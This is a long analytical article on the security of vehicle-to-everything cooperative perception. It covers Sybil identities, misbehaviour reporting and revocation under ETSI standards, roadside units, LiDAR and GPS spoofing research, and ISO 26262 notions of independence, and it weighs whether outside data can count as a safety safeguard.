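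Changing certificates can also erase a bad reputation. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (TS 103 759, January 2026) describes a trust scheme called T-VNets, in which every sender starts at 0.5. An attacker whose score had fallen to 0.2 could switch to an unused certificate and return to 0.5. A receiver could start new identities at a lower score, but that would also penalize every honest car that had just changed certificates.

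### What could expose the extra identities

An honest car uses one certificate at a time and changes it occasionally. The car's software enforces this, but the insider in the data fabrication experiments controls that software and could use several certificates at once. All of them are valid, so a receiver that checks each signature separately has no reason to reject any. Researchers have proposed stronger rules, for example in a 2019 paper by Trauernicht and Bißmeyer on the deterministic exclusion of Sybil attacks, which 5GAA's *Misbehaviour detection* (2022) cites.

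The receiver can learn more from physical measurements. Each of the three identities has to claim a position, but there is only one car. ETSI's examples of checks include comparing a claimed position with LiDAR, radar, the strength of the radio signal and the direction it came from. If a false car's claimed position is in open view, the ego vehicle's LiDAR should show empty road there. Signals from three cars in different streets should also not all arrive from the same direction.

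The attacker can place the false cars behind other vehicles or around a corner, where the ego vehicle can't use its LiDAR to check them. It can also vary its transmission power to imitate different distances. The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake, but the receiver needs suitable antennas to measure it.

P and Q may be able to see places that the ego vehicle can't. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) uses other vehicles' observations to check position messages, because changing pseudonyms makes misbehaviour harder to detect from a sender's own messages. If P's object message covers the place where a false car claims to be and lists no vehicle there, the ego vehicle has grounds to discount the false car's vote. But the attacker's other identities can report that they see the false car, so the ego vehicle then has to settle another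 vote, on whether that car exists.

### What cars can report, and who decides

If a car detects a contradiction, it can report the sender to a misbehaviour authority, the central body that investigates such reports and decides on a response. ETSI's standard sorts contradictions into five classes:

| Class | What is wrong with the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its values are implausible in themselves | A speed too high for that type of vehicle |
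| 2 | It conflicts with the sender's earlier messages of the same type | A change of position that doesn't match the speed |
| 3 | It conflicts with what the receiver knows about the surroundings | A car driving where the map shows a building |
| 4 | It conflicts with the receiver's sensors | A claimed position that LiDAR contradicts |
| 5 | It conflicts with the sender's other types of message or with other senders | Two cars claiming the same place |

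A report must include the suspicious messages with their signatures, so the authority can verify that the accused sender sent them. In classes 1, 2 and 5, the authority can usually also check the contradiction from the messages alone. In class 4, the evidence may be the reporter's own sensor readings, which a dishonest reporter could invent. The reporter also signs with a ticket, so an attacker with three tickets could send three apparently separate reports against one honest car.

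To discover this, the authority would have to find out whether the tickets belong to the same car. ETSI requires the report format to keep the authority from linking anyone's short-term and long-term identities. In its example of a full system, investigators may ask other bodies to help link pseudonyms. The information needed to expose a Sybil attack therefore exists, but investigators have to gather it.

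ETSI's definition of misbehaviour includes false information that a vehicle sends unintentionally. This makes sense for a faulty sensor, which is dangerous whatever its owner intends. But the definition would also cover an honest car whose detector misses an adversarial object, as in the TrustFlip attack. The authority would need enough evidence to recognise that someone had set up the contradiction.

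That car would be hard to report because the reporting standard doesn't yet have a module for shared object lists. The January 2026 edition has modules for European position messages and hazard warnings. It also includes a module for American position messages, taken from SAE International's J3287, the US counterpart to ETSI's standard. A general module covers observations that a car can't link to a particular application, but an invented pedestrian in a signed object message hardly fits that description.

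ETSI knew about this gap by 2020, when its *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* included an annex on object messages, with an attack model and a first list of open issues. A year later, *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* noted that a sender could report a false object in a properly authenticated message, and that standards bodies had not specified how to handle this. Two and a half years after ETSI standardized the object message, cars still had no standard report for false information about the objects in it, although the report format allows new modules.

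### Revocation takes days, braking takes seconds

A report can't protect the car that sends it. ETSI states that reporting is "not a real time process" and that a vehicle doesn't wait for the authority's decision. The car stores the report until it can connect through a mobile network, the owner's home Wi-Fi, a charging station or the diagnostic port at a garage.

The authority then has to investigate. According to ETSI, the European certificate policy left the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release, and ETSI's own standard covers the reports but not the response to them. If the authority decides to exclude a car, it can have the car added to a denylist, which certificate authorities use to refuse new tickets, or to a revocation list, which is also sent to vehicles.

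European policy requires revocation lists for enrolment and authorisation authorities. Under normal conditions, vehicles should be able to receive an update within a week of its publication. The main remedy against an individual car is for the enrolment authority to stop approving its requests. The car can still use the tickets it already has, and by the usual account it may have loaded up to three months' supply in advance, so an attacker could keep signing messages for weeks even if the investigation caused no delay.

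In the American scheme, revocation can take effect sooner because other cars receive a revocation list with the linkage seeds, which lets them reject the attacker's remaining certificates. But *SCMS CV Pilots Documentation* (2023) treats downloading the list as a separate procedure from revoking a vehicle's certificates, so a car that hasn't connected recently would still accept the attacker's messages.

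When CAD detected attacks in the Mcity recordings, its alarms came an average of 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. Revocation that takes a week can protect drivers who meet the attacker later, but the ego vehicle has to decide for itself how to react in those 1.5 seconds. ETSI leaves that local reaction outside the scope of its standard.

### Who can join the trust list

An attacker can easily get the radio hardware. European V2X messages can travel as Wi-Fi packets, and the forum thread *OpenTrafficMap* describes how hobbyists in Austria have captured them from live traffic for a public map. According to the description of *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk on the European certificate system that the security researcher Q Misell gave in October 2026, anyone with an ESP32, a cheap wireless chip, can send and receive these messages. Receivers that check signatures should reject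 messages from an attacker without a valid certificate, so the system's security depends on who can get one.

Misell also offered to explain to the audience how to get their own root authority onto the European trust list. A root authority certifies the enrolment and authorisation authorities below it, so an attacker who ran one could use them to issue tickets to any number of cars that don't exist. Limiting the tickets per car would not prevent this, because the attacker could invent more cars.

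The description doesn't mention a root authority obtained by deception, or a vehicle that acted on a false message. Joining the list is not in itself a breach, since many kinds of organisation can join. Van der Linden (2021) listed member states, private manufacturers and other public or private bodies as possible operators of root authorities in the European pilot. TÜVIT (2023), a German certification body, certified Volkswagen's root authority. INTEGRITY Security Services (2025), a commercial supplier, announced that it had been accepted onto the list at levels 1 and 2. Applicants have to identify themselves and, according to TÜV NORD, pass an audit.

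The seriousness of Misell's claim therefore depends on how thorough these checks are and at which level an outsider could join. In a short summary of the talk, *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, Laskov (2026) considers the security architecture acceptable but calls the organisations that establish trust the weakest link, without giving details. The Austrian project demonstrates that outsiders can receive the messages, but the claim that the admission process is weak still rests on argument.

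### Roadside units as senders

Traffic lights, overhead gantries and roadworks equipment can also send V2X messages, according to *Cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS)* from BSI, the German federal security office. Some already use the same certificate system as cars. Traficom's *C-ITS pilot final report* (2024) describes a Finnish trial in which a roadside unit at a junction in Tampere communicated with a vehicle using certificates from a root authority in the European scheme.

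A roadside unit has no driver whose journeys must be kept private, so it doesn't need a set of interchangeable pseudonyms. The American design gives it one certificate at a time for each application. This makes a Sybil attack from a single unit much harder and lets receivers build a lasting record of its reliability. The operator is usually a public body that can inspect the unit, repair it or switch it off.

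The same advantages make a compromised unit more dangerous. Suppose a roadside unit has earned a MATE trust score of 0.95, and an honest car that has just changed certificates has a score of 0.5. If the car reports a pedestrian and the unit falsely reports that the spot is free, the pedestrian's score is 1.5/3.45, or 0.43, so the unit outvotes the car without any extra identities. The unit sends the same false message to every vehicle at the junction, and if no other car can see the spot, no other report contradicts it.

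An attacker may not need to touch a roadside unit's software or keys. Luo and colleagues pointed out that a fixed sensor is an easy target for a laser. The attacker can return to the same place until the aim is right. If the laser removes a pedestrian from the scan, the uncompromised unit signs a false report with a valid certificate.

ETSI allows a vehicle to send misbehaviour reports to the authority through a roadside gateway, which may be the very unit being reported. The reports are encrypted for the authority, so the gateway can't read or rewrite them, but a compromised gateway could drop them. A car can avoid this by sending the report over a mobile network or waiting until it gets home to send it.

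In Tampere, the traffic-light controller sent its messages to both the roadside unit and a city data platform, which passed them to a mobile app. A driver with both a V2X radio and the app could receive the same information by two routes. This would help if one route failed or someone tampered with it, but an error in the controller would reach the driver by both routes.

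## When an outside source counts as independent

A common cause is a single fault or attack that makes several sources wrong together, such as an error in the Tampere controller. If an outside source shares a common cause with the ego vehicle's sensors, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right, since both could be wrong for the same reason. Each published defence guards against only some common causes, depending on which source it uses as its reference.

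| Defence | Data it expects to be false | Reference | What makes its sources fail together | What it is designed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour scans | Ego vehicle's LiDAR scan | Neighbour's scan | Two lasers, or one attack on software in both LiDARs | Detect, attribute and correct |
| CAD | Other vehicles' shared data | Ego vehicle's own map | A laser aimed at the ego vehicle, which corrupts its map and its detections | Detect; attribute only conflicts with the ego vehicle's map |
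| ROBOSAC | Shared feature maps | Ego vehicle's own detections | The same laser | Detect, and correct by excluding groups |
| PoseGuard | Shared features around one object | Ego vehicle's own sensors | The same laser | Detect |
| LUCIA | Shared feature maps | The group as a whole | Two or more attackers with similar features | Attribute, and correct by lowering weights |
| MATE | Shared object lists | Senders with the most trust | Several attackers or identities that report the same false object | Attribute, and score each object |
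| PRBI | Any vehicle's data | Last accepted frame | An attack already under way in the first frame | Attribute, and correct by excluding vehicles |

The methods in the first two rows conflict when the ego vehicle's LiDAR shows an obstacle where a neighbour reports bare road. The neighbour-scan method of Zhang, Li and colleagues relies on the neighbour and deletes the obstacle, while CAD, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the ego vehicle and keeps it, so neither method covers both attacks.

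A third source could settle a disagreement between two others if at most one of the three were wrong. But this protects against a single attack only if the attack can't reach two of the sources.

### The engineering definition

Carmakers already have a formal definition of independence in ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018). These malfunctions may be random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, or systematic failures, such as a bug in every copy of a program.

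Independence in this standard means the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for safety-analysis software. Failures $A$ and $B$ are dependent if the chance of both isn't simply the product of their separate chances:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \ne P(A)\,P(B).$$

Shared perception is open to both kinds of dependent failure. In a common cause failure, one event makes several elements fail, as when an error in satellite positioning misplaces the data from several cars. In a cascading failure, one element fails and makes another fail, as when a false feature map makes the ego vehicle's network miss a pedestrian whom its own LiDAR recorded.

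ISO 26262 has a separate term, freedom from interference, which requires only the absence of cascading failures. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* stresses that common cause failures do not affect whether it is achieved. A car that keeps incoming messages away from its own detector could therefore achieve freedom from interference and still share a common cause of failure with the sender.

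Independence can let a carmaker relax the requirements on each part. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. If two sufficiently independent elements each meet the same requirement, the designer may give each a lower grade, such as two at B instead of one at D. If the same fault can make both elements fail, neither meets the grade the hazard requires.

A designer can claim independence only after confirming that no dependent failure can violate a safety requirement, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs*. ISO includes this check, called dependent failure analysis, in the scope of Part 9 of the standard. *Qualifying Dependent Failure Analysis Within ISO26262* (2018), a conference paper on semiconductors, notes that Parts 9 and 11 give categories of events that can start dependent failures, but describes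 deciding which ones matter as a main challenge.

This analysis is feasible for two chips in one car because the manufacturer knows both designs. For V2X, the ego vehicle would need to know the LiDAR model, software version, map supplier and positioning system of an unfamiliar car. The European object message provides only part of this information, by describing the sender's sensors and their fields of view. ISO 26262 applies to systems installed in road vehicles, so it does not cover roadside units.

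ISO published Part 9 in December 2018 and marked it for revision in July 2024. The new edition entered ISO's work programme that October.

### How a small common cause changes the odds

Suppose three collaborators can see the ground behind a van, and an attacker has compromised each with a probability $p$ of 5%. (All the probabilities here are illustrative.) If the compromises are independent, the chance that at least two are false, enough to win a majority vote, is

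$$P_2 = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.00725,$$

or 0.7%. Now add a 2% chance, $c$, of an event that compromises all three, such as a malicious update to software that they share. The chance becomes

$$c + (1-c)P_2 = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00725 = 0.0271,$$

or 2.7%, almost four times as high. The common cause also makes each collaborator slightly more likely to be compromised, but this accounts for little of the difference. If the separate risk is lowered so that each collaborator's total risk stays at 5%, the chance of a false majority is still 2.3%.

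Adding collaborators hardly helps while the common cause remains. Going from three voters to five lowers the chance of a false majority only from 2.7% to 2.1%, and no number of extra voters of the same kind can bring it below 2%. Without the common cause, the same change lowers the chance from 0.7% to 0.1%. Removing the shared update mechanism would therefore protect the ego vehicle more than adding two cars.

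### Random errors and chosen errors

The calculation assumes that a compromise happens with a fixed probability, like a hardware fault. But an attacker can choose where and when an attack will do the most harm. Two sources may pass every test for shared random faults and still be easy to deceive together.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AdvGPS*, measured this difference for satellite positioning. Before the ego vehicle can combine a collaborator's LiDAR points with its own, it has to convert them to its own coordinates:

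$$P_{\text{ego}} = T\,P_{\text{collaborator}}.$$

The matrix $T$ comes from the positions and headings of the two cars. If a collaborator's position is off by a metre, everything it reports is also off by a metre, even if its LiDAR and software work perfectly.

The researchers altered the collaborators' positions in OPV2V, the simulated dataset that many of the other attacks use. They kept every change within the average errors that an earlier study had measured on real receivers: 1.118 metres horizontally, 1.395 metres in height and 0.141 degrees in heading. They used an optimization program to search for the most damaging changes. It made the shifted points and the resulting features differ as much as possible from the originals, and it increased the errors of a substitute detector. The researchers then tried the same changes on five other fusion models that the program had not used.

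These are the AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5 when only the position was wrong. The ego vehicle scored 55.7 without collaboration.

| Fusion model | Correct positions | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 91.8 | 65.7 | 50.2 |
| F-Cooper | 89.8 | 52.6 | 29.9 |
| V2VAM | 92.0 | 56.8 | 42.2 |
| V2X-ViT | 92.8 | 58.9 | 43.3 |
| CoBEVT | 90.4 | 57.0 | 39.7 |

Random position errors removed most of the benefit of collaboration, but four of the five models still did slightly better than the ego vehicle alone. When an attacker chose the errors, within the same size limit, all five did worse than the ego vehicle alone. Testing only with random errors would have made collaboration look at least harmless for four of the models. Limiting the size of position errors wouldn't expose the attack either, because each error is of ordinary size.

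The experiment shows how sensitive fusion is to position errors, but it doesn't show that someone could carry out the attack on a road. Nobody transmitted false satellite signals. The program used the cars' LiDAR scans and the true positions of the objects to choose a separate error for each collaborator. A real attacker would have to control the positions that several receivers calculate to within about a metre. The permitted errors are also large for test vehicles. The CAD paper assumes positioning accurate to within 0.1 metres, and a car with that accuracy could reject a one-metre shift.

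Cars can also agree perfectly when they share a positioning error. If every car's estimated position, including the ego vehicle's, is off by the same distance in the same direction, the error cancels out in $T$. The scans line up and no consistency check raises an alarm, but every object is in the wrong place on the stored map. A roadside unit could expose the error because surveyors have measured its position, so that position doesn't depend on a satellite signal.

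### What vehicles have in common

Cars that share feature maps usually run the same detection network, so if one misses an object, any other car viewing it from the same side will probably miss it too. In their TrustFlip tests, Liu and colleagues used a physical object to make an honest vehicle look dishonest. They gave every vehicle the same detector, so the results don't show whether vehicles with different detectors would disagree more or less.

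A shared map is an easily overlooked reason why two cars with independent scans can make the same error. Both the neighbour-scan method and CAD begin by deleting LiDAR points that, according to a stored map, come from walls or from ground off the road. If the map wrongly places part of a new crosswalk off the road, both cars delete the points of a pedestrian standing there.

One operator may run all the roadside units at a junction, or in a whole city, from one control system. A manufacturer may send the same update to every car in its fleet. An attacker may also use several identities, each with a valid certificate, so that a single car appears to be several sources.

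These causes differ in how much extra work and money an attacker needs to corrupt a second source. A second laser costs about as much as the first, and someone has to aim it. An insider can use a second identity with no extra effort because its car already holds the certificates. An attack that exploits a flaw in one LiDAR's software may work on every LiDAR of that model. The extra work and money needed are a better measure of independence against an attacker than the probability that both sources fail at once.

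### What other standards ask of outside data

ISO 26262 doesn't address the nominal performance of a system. If a detector works as designed but misses an unusual object, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard, which it calls a functional insufficiency. A carmaker that uses V2X and follows this standard would have to consider late, missing and inaccurate reports as conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards.

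The main standard is ISO/SAE 21434 (2021). It requires the manufacturer to identify threats and the paths an attacker could take, rate how feasible each path is and how much harm it could do, and decide how to treat the risk. A false object message from a valid participant fits this process well. But the standard covers the vehicle's own systems and interfaces. Manufacturers can consider external systems in the analysis, but the standard sets no requirements for them.

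UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. If that argument relied on a roadside unit to reveal pedestrians, the developer would have to state this and support it with evidence, including evidence of what happens when the unit is absent or wrong.

UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union applies when it approves new vehicle types, is the most specific about V2X. Its Annex 5 lists the right threats, including impersonated V2X messages, Sybil attacks and malicious messages from other vehicles or infrastructure, but the measures it lists for them mainly stop outsiders. Against impersonated and malicious messages, it calls for the vehicle to verify that what it receives is authentic and intact, but an insider passes the authenticity check. Against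 Sybil attacks, it calls for secure storage of cryptographic keys, which doesn't stop a car from using several certificates that the authorities gave it.

### Conditions for independence

An outside source can be independent of the ego vehicle's sensors only for a particular place and a particular set of faults and attacks. This requires that no single fault or attack in that set can make both the source and the sensors wrong about whether the place is occupied.

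A separate viewpoint protects against attacks that depend on direction, such as a laser aimed at one car. However, TrustFlip exploits the same separation. Honest cars have more reason to disagree when their viewpoints are more independent, so a disagreement is weaker evidence of who is dishonest.

The source also needs a view of the disputed place, so the ego vehicle should count its sources for each patch of ground rather than for each junction. Distance also limits what a source can see. More than 80% of CAD's false alarms concerned places at least 60 metres from any honest vehicle, beyond the range of CAD's maps.

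Separate software gives less protection than it seems to. The position errors chosen in AdvGPS worked on five networks that the attacker's program had never used, and PosePert, which shifts a car's position slightly, worked even when the attacker and victim had different networks. A different method protects better than another network trained for the same task. CAD's maps, for example, come from geometry and clustering, so an object that fools a neural network can still appear as a cluster of points. This protection is still limited, because TrustFlip's open shape lets the laser beams through and leaves few points to cluster.

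Separate control means that no single person or organization can change what both sources report. Certificates can't establish this for cars, because privacy rules hide which certificates belong to the same car. The ego vehicle could count only senders that its own sensors can match to a physical car, but it would then lose the senders around the corner, which it needs most. Separate control is easier to establish for roadside units, because their operators are known.

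The ego vehicle has to make the comparison before fusion, while it still has two separate results. Late fusion allows this, which is why it resisted removal attacks. A car with intermediate fusion can still do this if it also runs its detector on its own data alone and keeps that result.

The car also needs a defined response to missing data, since an attacker can jam a radio more easily than forge a convincing object. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a van when the car is 6 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car stops within 6 metres from 20 km/h but needs 11 metres from 30 km/h. If it drives at 30 km/h because a roadside unit reports that the ground behind the van is free, it must slow to 20 km/h when the reports stop. Slowing gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes almost 10 metres. The car must therefore detect the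 loss of reports well before it reaches the van, and must never treat missing reports as a sign that the ground is free.

Finally, the check has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works. CARLO, the detector that looks for laser beams passing through solid objects, became less accurate when Zhang and colleagues limited the share of points that passed through surfaces to less than 30%. Its true positive rate fell from 77.7% to 63.8% and its false positive rate rose from 3.9% to 14.7%, while the attack's success rate fell by only 5.6%. PoseGuard hasn't yet been tested in a comparable way.

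Such a test should include the rule that combines the sources. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that fusion logic is a dependency too, and that an attacker can target the algorithm that reconciles conflicting data. The test should also extend to the brakes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that an error in one component doesn't guarantee harm to the vehicle, because later stages may filter it out. Similarly, an alarm prevents a collision only if the car responds in time. In their 2026 work on PosePert, Zhang and colleagues also call for security tests of the whole driving system.

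Of the sources in the crosswalk example, the camera on the signal pole comes closest to meeting these conditions. It is a different kind of sensor from the ego vehicle's LiDAR and has a clear view of the crosswalk from a different angle. Its operator is known, and it sends finished object detections. An attacker would need one method for the car's LiDAR and another for the camera or its roadside unit, but no published test has attacked both sources in such a pair.

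### Outside data that can only add caution

A car can also limit the harm from a dishonest source without knowing which source it is. Under one simple rule, outside reports may make the car more careful but may never cancel something that its own sensors have detected. If $O_0$ is the ground that the ego vehicle detects as occupied and each $O_i$ is the ground that a collaborator reports as occupied, the car avoids

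$$O_0 \cup O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_N.$$

The neighbour-scan method does the opposite, since the vehicle avoids only ground that is occupied or hidden in both scans. To see the difference, suppose there is one collaborator, and each source independently misses a pedestrian 10% of the time and reports a false obstacle at a given place 1% of the time. Suppose also that every attack on a source succeeds.

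| Situation | Car stops if either source reports an obstacle | Car stops only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, pedestrian present | Misses her in 1% of cases | Misses her in 19% |
| Insider leaves her out | Misses her in 10% | Misses her in 100% |
| Laser hides her from the ego vehicle | Misses her in 10% | Misses her in 100% |
| No attack, empty road | Stops needlessly in 2% | Stops needlessly in 0.01% |
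| Insider invents an obstacle | Stops needlessly in 100% | Stops needlessly in 1% |
| Laser creates an obstacle | Stops needlessly in 100% | Stops needlessly in 1% |

The rule limits removal attacks on either source. If an insider omits the pedestrian, the ego vehicle's own detection remains, and if a laser hides her from the ego vehicle, the neighbour's report remains. In each case, the ego vehicle is about as safe as it would be with the remaining source alone. The rule should also help against the version of PosePert that moves a stopped car out of the lane, if the ego vehicle keeps its own box for that car.

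The drawback is needless braking. Any insider can stop the car by inventing an object, and the car can't use its neighbours' reports to dismiss a phantom created by a laser. Even without an attack, ten collaborators that each have a 1% chance of a false report would make the car stop needlessly in about 10% of cases. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and attackers could stop the car to harass the people in it.

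A car could reduce this problem by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. After one unconfirmed outside report, it might slow gently until its own sensors can see the reported location, and brake hard only if a collision is close or a second independent source agrees. This makes a false report less likely to cause a crash, but gives the car less time to stop if the report is true. For example, a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van may be visible to only one source until gentle braking can no longer prevent a collision.

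The rule also gives no protection where the ego vehicle has detected nothing. If an insider reports the ground behind the van as free, the car has no detection of its own to preserve, and it is safe only if it would have slowed down for the van anyway.

### Safeguard or advice

The best case for counting V2X as a safeguard is that it can cover places no sensor on the car can see. A camera across the street can detect a pedestrian behind a van, which even a better LiDAR on the car can't do. FHWA's simulations show how much such a report could help in particular scenarios. The report doesn't have to be infallible, since the car's own sensors aren't either. If the car uses outside data only to become more cautious, an attacker who wants to hide a visible pedestrian has to defeat both the car's sensors and the outside source. Engineers can also do much of the analysis on a fixed roadside unit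 that they can't do on passing cars. They can inspect its software, survey its position, map its field of view and test how the car behaves without it.

The strongest argument for treating V2X as advisory only is that a carmaker can't show that unknown cars are independent sources. It doesn't know which cars will be nearby, what software they run or who controls them, and an attacker can choose a corner where no honest car has a view. A valid certificate doesn't solve any of these problems. A safeguard must also be available when the car needs it, but a V2X message may be late, jammed or never sent. On this view, the car must be acceptably safe with the radio switched off, and outside warnings may add safety but can't count towards the safety case.

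Both positions allow the car to slow down for a warning. They disagree about whether a report of free ground should let it pass the van at 30 km/h instead of 20. If it does, one false message can have the same effect as a removal attack. The advisory position is stronger for a report from an unknown car, because nobody can check most of the conditions for independence in advance. An audited roadside unit has a better claim to independence, but the higher speed would still depend on a single source whenever no other uncompromised sensor can see behind the van.
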